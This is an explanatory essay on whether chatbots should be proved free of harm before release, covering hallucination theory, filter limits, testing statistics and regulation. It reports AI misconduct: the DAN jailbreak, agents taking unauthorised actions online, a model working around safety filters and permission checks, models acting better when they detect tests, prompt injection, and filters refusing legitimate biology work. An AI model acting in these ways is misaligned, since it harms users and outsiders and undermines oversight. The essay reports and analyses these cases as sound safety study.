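# Should generative AI be proved safe before public release, or left to informed users?

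## How generative AI reaches the public and what can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content on request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. Since late 2022, companies have offered chatbots to the public knowing that some replies would be false, offensive or dangerous, and people have argued about whether they should. Some critics want a company to show that a system stays within strict limits on harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Others accept imperfect systems if companies release them in stages to people who choose to use them and know their faults. They also ask whether chatbots do more harm than the search engines and websites people already had.

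### Why nobody can list the output in advance

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that developers adjust by training it on huge amounts of text. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that a language model instead learns patterns from examples, so there are no written rules to check for mistakes.

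Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" 95 percent and "Sydney" 4 percent. About one time in 25 the draw yields "Sydney", and the rest of the reply builds on it, perhaps with a fluent paragraph about the harbour. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each worked out from everything before it:

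P(reply | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | request, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A developer can remove most of the randomness by always choosing the most likely word. Replies then become repeatable and the occasional "Sydney" disappears, but where the model gives a wrong word the highest probability, it makes that mistake every time. The larger difficulty is the range of possible requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a team of testers could try, and some users deliberately look for the odd ones. Scott Aaronson's February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* describes how users got round ChatGPT's safeguards by telling it to play "DAN", short for Do Anything Now. In that role it would explain why shoplifting is awesome, though it sometimes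 dropped the role partway and added that nobody should do this in real life.

Developers make harmful replies rarer by training models further, rewarding good replies and penalising bad ones, and by adding filters that block some requests and some output. These measures don't provide a complete list of what a model can still produce.

### The forms of release

A company can choose how much of a finished model to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the options as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The forms of release that matter most for chatbots differ mainly in what the company can withdraw afterwards.

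| Form of release | What people outside the company can do | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | Everything |
| Selected partners | Try the system on the company's terms | The model, the filters and each partner's access |
| Paid interface for developers (an "API") | Send requests from their own programs and build products on the model | The model, the filters, the rate of use and each customer's access |
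| Consumer app | Type requests into a website or phone app | The model, the filters, the length of conversations and the service itself |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it and alter it | Later versions only; existing copies stay in use |

A developer keeps a good deal of control over a model that stays on its own servers. Toby Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as letting the developer enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. The control has gaps, though. Solaiman points out that a company can't fully see whether approved users share passwords or screens with other people. An API also puts a second company between the developer and the public, as when a shop runs its customer service on another company's model. Closing a service also doesn't remove the text it has already produced.

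Solaiman ranks the consumer app as more closed than the API, because app users can do little with the model besides type into it, while programmers can probe it and sometimes retrain it. But far more people can use an app than can write a program. A cautious company therefore has to decide whether it worries more about a few skilled users or many ordinary ones.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but that determined people will find or keep a copy. Anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards away, and the developer can't make users install a fix. But open weights also let researchers without large budgets study a model, adapt it to a minority language or run it on their own machines so that sensitive data stays private. Weights sometimes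 become public before the company intends. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked twelve days after the hosted release began.

### Three kinds of harm

The first kind of harm falls on the user. A person asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, gets a confident but wrong answer, and takes both. This person chose to ask, could have read a warning, and might have checked the answer with a pharmacist.

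Generative AI can also harm people other than the user. For example, a fraudster can use a chatbot to write convincing fake bank messages, then send them to strangers who never chose to use the chatbot and never saw its warnings. The chatbot may have worked exactly as the fraudster wanted. Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe it is.

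The remaining kind comes from the system's own actions. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by means such as running programs or using websites, can do things nobody asked for. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* covers several such cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in July; in one, a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave the model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

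Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for its tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers would encounter such behaviour. But testing alone put outsiders at risk, and a rule that covers only public release would not address that risk.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds to harm through the user, and malfunctions include wrong answers and agents that act in unintended ways. Systemic risks, such as job losses, arise from the spread of the technology as a whole, so testing one product before its launch would hardly reveal them.

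### From GPT-2 to agents

The argument over release began well before chatbots were popular. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in steps over nine months while it studied possible misuse. Meta moved faster with Galactica, a model trained on scientific knowledge, releasing it on 15 November 2022. People could ask the public demo for a literature review or research paper on nearly any subject, Silicon UK reported, and Meta shut it down after three days amid reports of racist, dangerous and incorrect output. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that the demo's filter also rejected requests about racism and AIDS, subjects on which scientists write a great deal. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code after Meta withdrew the demo.

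OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that month. It too made things up, but it stayed online, and by the following February a hundred million people had signed up. That February, Microsoft opened a preview of a GPT-based chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days journalists were publishing bizarre conversations in which the chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, produced declarations of love for a *New York Times* reporter and tirades against one from the *Washington Post*. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a report on the first week, Microsoft said that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It traced the trouble to sessions of fifteen or more questions, which could confuse the model or draw it into the user's own tone. It also said that work on such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Around 17 February, according to the software developer Simon Willison, it imposed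 a limit of 50 messages a day and five per conversation, which it soon began to relax. Microsoft then let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a live product quickly, as Microsoft did with Bing within days. A fairly simple test, a long conversation, ought to have revealed the fault in Bing before release.

In 2022 and 2023, complaints about generative AI were mostly about false or offensive text. By 2026 they also included the actions of AI agents. Axios reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and some higher-risk training, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to selected partners first.

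The number of people exposed has grown as well. At the end of July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced that its products had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that by early November ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Google built its chatbot, AI Mode, into its search page, and *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT* (Battelle, 2026) says more than a billion people then began using it "almost overnight". The two audiences surely overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Many of Google's users came to search the web and found a chatbot there, which weakens the idea that the public chooses these systems knowingly.

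### What the two sides want

Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI when he wrote his post, fairly states the strict view, though he rejects it. On this view, if OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT out of an "evil mode" despite all its training, there is little hope of controlling much stronger successors. Current safeguards are band-aids that may breed complacency, and the remedy is to stop developing these models or keep them from the public until critics are satisfied that they are safe. Scale strengthens the case, because if a billion people each ask one question a day and one reply in a million does serious damage, a thousand replies do serious damage every day. Some of the people harmed never agreed to the risk, and a company can't undo a release once the weights are public. *The Great AI Release*, an opinion piece from the United Nations University, calls the public launch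 "one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in human history".

Aaronson based his own case on the harm that had occurred so far. He knew of no deaths after a hundred million sign-ups, and he proposed that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001 percent of what society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters. He worried that if safety advocates treat every rude or mistaken reply as a dangerous failure, nobody will listen when a serious one occurs. He argued that restriction has victims too, citing opponents of nuclear power who felt sure they were protecting the world but deepened its dependence on fossil fuels by making nuclear power expensive. Enforcing a ban can also do damage.

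Aaronson counted harm three months after ChatGPT's launch, when chatbots did little except produce text, so a low count then doesn't show that agents in 2026 are safe. He allowed for this by saying he disagreed with the critics "for now".

Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A defender of early release will conclude that only careful use in the real world can show how a system behaves, while a critic will reply that a company unable to test its product shouldn't be selling it. The strength of that reply depends on how much harm an undetected failure could do, which is far less for a chatbot that gets a football score wrong than for an agent that can break into other people's computers.

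Many proposals fall between requiring proof of safety and relying on informed users. The United Nations University piece proposes that release should have begun with lower-risk uses, with literacy programmes, content checks and regulation required before wider access. It cites no evidence that this would have worked, but it argues that full restriction was impractical because open models were already spreading and competitors would have replaced any company that held back. *MAIAM* would create tiers of access based on the user's purpose, from learning to frontier work, with public regulators in charge of the tiers and a limit on what the systems may do.

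Few people ask for no failures or no limits at all. Aaronson was himself designing a watermark to make AI-written text detectable, hoping to discourage cheating and propaganda. One commenter on the post came close to wanting no limits, asking for open-source versions that would run without censors. Even the demand to keep chatbots from the public until critics are satisfied could allow some failures, depending on what would satisfy the critics.

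## What a zero-failure standard would demand and whether a language model can meet it

A zero-failure standard bars a company from releasing a system that can still produce a specified kind of harmful result. It sounds like the standard people apply to other products. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, and asked why the standard should be different for an AI agent.

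Carmakers sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail, because no brake is perfect. They can say exactly what a failure is (the car doesn't stop within a set distance from a set speed), test for it, and sell the car once failures are rare enough. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it delayed its latest model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, so it wasn't demanding zero failures.

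### Four meanings of "no failures"

A nurse trying to keep a patient safe might ask a chatbot at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. A person thinking about suicide could ask in exactly the same words to find a dose that would harm them.

Taken literally, a zero-failure standard means a chatbot must never give anyone a harmful output. But a nurse and a person in crisis can ask for the same figure in identical words, so the chatbot can only be sure of withholding it from the person in crisis by withholding it from the nurse too. Better training doesn't solve this, because the text doesn't show which of them is asking. If one in a thousand people who send those words is in danger, a chatbot that answers makes one mistake per thousand requests, and one that declines makes 999. Asking users about their job would help a little, but they can lie.

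A weaker standard requires no failures on a fixed list of requests. A chatbot can meet this standard, and outsiders can check that it has. The people who write the test have to decide what counts as a good answer to the dose question. They might include a version in which the user has already mentioned wanting to die, where the chatbot should withhold the figure and offer support. In another version, a nurse might describe a patient, and the chatbot should answer. The test writers would probably disagree about the question asked without any context. A pass also covers only the wordings on the list. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix what caused it.

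Some people want zero tolerance only for a short list of outcomes, such as sexual images of children or real help with weapons that could kill thousands. That standard wouldn't cover the dose question unless suicide were on the list. Sexual images of children are easier to rule out, because no ordinary user has a good reason to request one and the chatbot needn't work out who is asking. Weapons are harder, as in the nurse's case, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need some of the same biology.

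Finally, "zero" can mean a risk so small that everyone treats it as nil, as regulators of food and chemicals sometimes do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes roughly this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Under this definition, a chatbot may answer the dose question if its answer is unlikely enough to contribute to a death. Someone must then set the threshold and show that the system meets it.

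### The system that refuses everything

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every request will never reveal a dangerous dose, so it meets the literal standard today, but it is useless. False statements can be avoided in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

A standard that counts only harmful output rewards refusal, and a program that refused everything would pass it. Testers therefore also have to count false refusals, in which a system declines a harmless and legitimate request. Some of these do harm. A nurse may not get a figure they need, and a frightened person who gets a flat refusal may close the app and talk to nobody.

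Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published on 1 September, gives rates for two kinds of mistake, facilitating harm and refusing harmless requests. It covers the model on its own and on the company's consumer site, where a "system prompt" adds standing instructions, including some about safety. Without those instructions, the model gave a reply that facilitated harm to about 53 of every thousand harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With them, it failed on about five harmful requests per thousand and refused about three harmless ones per thousand. Most people would consider that a good trade, but the reduction in harmful replies came with some refusals of harmless requests.

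A new model can improve on both kinds of mistake at once. On the consumer site, Fable 5.1 did better on both than Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier Anthropic model that refused about 15 harmless requests per thousand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in production, which can block far more requests than the model refuses. When it launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but would act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers working in the affected subjects reported more refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark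 Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35 percent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

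Yet in Anthropic's own test of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused only 0.59 percent of them on the consumer site. The question sets differ, and a blocked user could still get an answer from the weaker model. But a virologist could learn almost nothing from the average about whether the product was usable. A fair count of false refusals has to include those caused by the filters and report the worst-affected groups separately.

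### Why language models state falsehoods

A chatbot can also harm the nurse's patient by getting the dose wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied why models produce confident falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

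Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text is true, some people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all, and a model can't work them out from any pattern. A model that imitates well learns that a date belongs in the sentence, but not which date. Spreading its probability evenly over the year is reasonable, but a date drawn from that spread will be wrong 364 times in 365.

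To make this general, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. They then imagine a sorting test. Half the items are real training text and half are errors picked at random, and the model counts an item as valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of items it sorts wrongly m. Then

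error rate when generating text ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the items it counts as valid and the frequency of those items in the training text. It is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies.

Twice m is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of real text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate accepted errors at least as often as their share of E. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to statements below the cut-off is about equal to the share of real text it rejects. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest comes from errors. Adding the probabilities of the errors above and below the cut-off gives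 the bound.

Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny and barely lowers the bound. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts with no pattern, a model's expected error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, we can expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

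Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the models produced by pretraining, although their work is sometimes cited as proof that it is unavoidable in general. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training could bring a chatbot somewhat closer to that. The researchers blame the slow progress on how common tests are scored. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They propose stating in each question that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold for answering. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p). That is positive only if p is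 above 0.9, so below that the model should say it doesn't know.

Developers still face this choice. Anthropic found that its September 2026 model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

The theorem concerns falsehood, which overlaps only partly with harm, since accurate information about a lethal dose can lead to a death and a wrong football score is harmless. Some of this mathematics also defines "fact" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the theory, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treats a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. These results don't rule out a chatbot that never states a falsehood, but they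 suggest that it would have to say "I don't know" very often, which brings back the problem of false refusals.

### What filters can and cannot guarantee

If the model can't be trusted, a company might filter out harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful replies before they reach the user. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an efficient filter doesn't always exist.

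For requests, their proof uses a cryptographic puzzle whose contents stay hidden from anyone who hasn't done a set amount of computing. They construct a model that does the computing and acts on the hidden instructions. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or tell the harmful request from an innocent one. For replies, they prove that, given any model, one can construct a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful replies from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

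Both proofs assume that the puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers think. The result about requests also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, which is reasonable, since a company that trusted an equally capable filter could offer that to the public instead. The filter must also let innocent requests through, because otherwise one that blocked everything would succeed. The result about replies applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. They accept that a filter is trivial to build where anyone can see that a reply is harmful.

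The largest assumption is the model itself, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof and whose behaviour they admit may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that some possible models defeat every efficient filter, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. They reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and point to a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network in which thieves used a seemingly theoretical weakness to take more than 60 million dollars. That's a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often filters on real products fail. A company that wants a guarantee also needs to know something about the inside of the model.

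Neither theorem touches the difficulty with the dose question. No amount of computing can separate two requests that are word for word the same.

### How many clean tests would be enough

Without a proof, a company has to rely on testing. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of a failure, and sees no failures at all. The probability of such a clean run is

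(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a tester runs n trials without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean run would have had less than one chance in twenty. At that confidence level, a thousand clean trials show a rate below 0.3 percent, and a million show one below three in a million.

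A service that handles a billion conversations a day would have a thousand failures a day at a rate of one per million. To average one failure a year, it would need a rate of one in 365 billion. Showing that by testing would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure.

That is three years of the service's entire traffic, whatever the service's size. A good system could also fail the test, since a chatbot that fails on average only once in ten years would have about a one in four chance of failing during the trial.

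Somebody also has to judge all those replies. People couldn't read 1.1 trillion of them, so another program would do it, and if it wrongly flagged one reply in a million, it would produce 1.1 million false alarms. Human experts can't settle every case either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which clinicians judged whether replies about suicide and other mental health subjects were desirable, and agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

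Testers would need far fewer trials if the standard covered only a short list of outcomes. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 touches on weapons that could kill thousands, and that the others carry no such risk. The service then has 10,000 relevant conversations a day, and one failure a year is a rate of one in 3.65 million. Testers would need about 11 million trials on that subject without a failure, which an automated system could plausibly run. But they would have to know what the relevant conversations look like, and they are unlikely to get typical examples from people planning an attack.

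### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Current testing does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

Anthropic's tests of longer conversations use another Claude model to play the user, following a description written by the company's policy experts. One set, on covert influence campaigns, has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. If those were 160 independent samples of real use, zero failures would show a failure rate below about 2 percent. But ten conversations from the same scenario resemble each other, so they count for less than ten separate ones. The simulated user's behavior is also limited to what the experts describe and the model generates.

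Attackers make the calculation even less reliable because they search for requests that make the model fail, then repeat or share them. If each attempt has an independent one in a thousand chance of success, someone who tries a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by giving an automated attacker multiple attempts and passing the model only if it resists them all. Determined testers still sometimes get past the safeguards on 2026 models.

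Models can also notice that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues reported, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. If a model completed a million trials without failing, but recognised nine in ten as tests and behaved better in those, only the other 100,000 would show how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit on its failure rate would then rise from three in a million to thirty in a million. A tester who doesn't know how many tests the model recognised can't calculate a limit.

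OpenAI looks for signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before answering. It counts passages about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. The count misses anything the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the previous model. Six days after publishing the safety report, the company expanded its limitations section to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

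The system under test also changes quickly. Anthropic published its report on Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced the successor ten weeks later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, most of a three-year trial would be spent testing a model that its maker had already replaced.

### What the companies measured

Failures appear even in published tests, which run far fewer than a trillion trials. These are Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 on two of the most sensitive subjects, restated as the share of cases in which the model did not respond as it should.

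| Test | Failures without a system prompt | Failures on the consumer site |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single requests | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Child safety, longer conversations | 16% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 0.70% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, longer conversations | 40% | 6% |

The figures for longer conversations are rough, with a margin of error of 14 points either way on the 40 percent and seven on the 6 percent. Anthropic also made the tests difficult on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Even so, it is clear enough that the model is much more reliable over one message than over many, and that the standing instructions make a large difference. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, some of which may be worse.

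Some of the failures are arguable. In one test, a user asked for an injection dose, and the model declined to give it but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict and can fail such a reply for its procedural detail, even when it discourages drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might call the same reply good practice. Under a zero-failure standard, whether the company could release the product would depend on how this disagreement was resolved.

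Models still fail even on subjects where hardly anyone would tolerate a failure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, on deliberately hard examples from real use in 2025, the share of acceptable replies on sexual content involving minors rose from 90.6 to 95.9 percent between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Anthropic's September 2026 model outputs only text, so it cannot generate an abusive image directly. But when testers asked for technical help with systems that generate or distribute such material, a small number of its replies gave some help, and fewer did once Anthropic added its production safeguards.

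OpenAI reports a better figure for agents facing "prompt injection", in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of test attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. About two attacks in a thousand still succeeded, and an attacker can easily make a thousand attempts. Figures from actual use are rarer. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of its September model and found that it worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of replies and actions, always to finish the user's task. That rate would be impressive for most software, but a literal zero-failure standard would have kept the model off the market.

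None of these figures measures how often people in danger use a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With a billion weekly users, 0.15 percent would be 1.5 million people.

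This measures exposure and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or answered badly. Some of those people may have found the conversation helpful. OpenAI says that updates to the model and its safeguards cut the replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent, but it doesn't give the rate before or after in its announcement. On more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them, the updated model met the guidelines 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent before. Because those conversations were unusually hard, the remaining 9 percent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.5 million people received a bad reply.

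The exposure figure does show that the dose question matters in practice, because many people in crisis use ChatGPT every week and OpenAI has trouble identifying them. A detector for something this rare has to flag many people who are fine to catch most of those who aren't. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

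### What mathematicians can prove about software

Some software can be proved free of certain failures without running a trillion trials. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One proof shows that certain simple programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs no tester would have thought to try.

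A proof like this starts from an exact definition of the fault. For example, a computer can check line by line that a program never reads memory outside the space it reserved. Nobody has written a comparable definition of harmful speech. The clinicians who disagreed about a quarter of the time were using their judgment, which a programmer can't turn into a formula without deciding which of them was right. The impossibility theorems assume that this sorting has already been done. Kalai and colleagues start with statements already divided into valid ones and errors. Ball and colleagues suppose a "harmfulness oracle", a perfect judge of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

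Engineers can still prove useful things about the software around a model. Proving that a filter never passes a particular phrase has limited value, because a chatbot can say the same thing in other words. Proving that an agent's program can't open an internet connection is more useful, because the agent needs one to break into strangers' computers. But such a proof covers only the set-up it describes, so it doesn't protect against a misconfigured test environment like the one in Anthropic's July incident.

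A zero-failure standard therefore suits some of the things agents do better than it suits what chatbots say. The rule "Never transfer money without the owner's approval" is nearly precise enough for a program to enforce, unlike "Never say anything that could hurt somebody."

### Zero as an aim

A defender of the zero-failure standard can accept all of this and still want to keep it. Nobody can prove that a hospital will never operate on the wrong patient, but a hospital that aims for zero will investigate every case, while one that allows five a year may ignore the first four. An AI company with an acceptable failure rate has a similar temptation to stop looking for failures once it reaches that rate. Aiming for zero also means the company has to explain each failure, so the person harmed doesn't have to show that the failure rate was too high.

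This seems right, but a regulator can't use an aim to decide whether a company may release a product. If it required literally zero failures before release, it would have to ban every chatbot that answers questions or ignore its own rule. Companies would also have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse any doubtful request, which would leave the nurse without help.

A zero-failure standard is easier to defend if it covers only a short list of harms. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage when one does. If the damage could be thousands of deaths, even a very small chance of success matters, and a company can justify many false refusals to reduce it. Anthropic makes roughly this choice. It judges that its September 2026 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon,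 so it offers the model to the public only with filters on biology. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider margin of safety and accepts that its filters will block some harmless work.

For failures on such a list, "no tolerance" can describe how a company responds to a failure, even though it can't promise that there will be none. It could promise to treat every confirmed case as an emergency and to withdraw the feature until it has fixed the fault. Outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise without running a trillion trials. This only works while the company controls the model, so for open weights the evidence about the listed failures has to come before release.

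## Setting a limit on harm above zero

A regulator who stops requiring zero harm has to choose another limit. American regulators faced this problem decades ago, after lawmakers and officials had tried to rule out any cancer risk from certain chemicals.

### How zero-risk rules fared

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The rule was easy to state and hard to lobby against because it left no room to argue about an acceptable level of cancer risk.

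Better chemical tests made the rule much stricter than it had been in 1958. Laboratories in the 1950s could usually detect a substance at a few parts per million, and within a few decades they could detect parts per billion. They then found traces of forbidden chemicals in food that had previously passed as clean, though the food was no more dangerous than before. A zero-failure rule for chatbots would likewise become stricter whenever testers got better at finding failures.

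The clause also protected older products. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while more dangerous old ones stayed in use. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to disregard trivial risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the law didn't allow this. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in people.

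The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the amount allowed in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that nobody knew of a safe level. The court struck down the new limit. According to its lead opinion, "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and the agency first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk. The opinion contrasted a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water, which clearly wouldn't be significant, with a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes, which might well be. OSHA then estimated the risk from benzene and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987. The court's demand for evidence was reasonable, but workers waited seven years for a limit that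 turned out to be justified.

In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most a worker should face, and one in 10,000 as the most that others should impose on a member of the public. It regards a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a business must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

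These limits apply to the risk to one person, and they are less reassuring when a product has a billion users. If each user faced a one in a million risk of death per year from a chatbot, about a thousand would die each year. The British guidance has a separate test for large accidents, which treats an event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 per year. AI probably needs both a limit for the individual user and a limit for everyone together.

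### Calculating expected harm

To use limits like these, a regulator needs an estimate of how much harm a model would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a method for cases where people misuse a model to hurt others. They calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack with the model and without it, subtract, and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

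Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage per success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model, and 0 marks the baseline without it. The result depends heavily on which tools the baseline includes.

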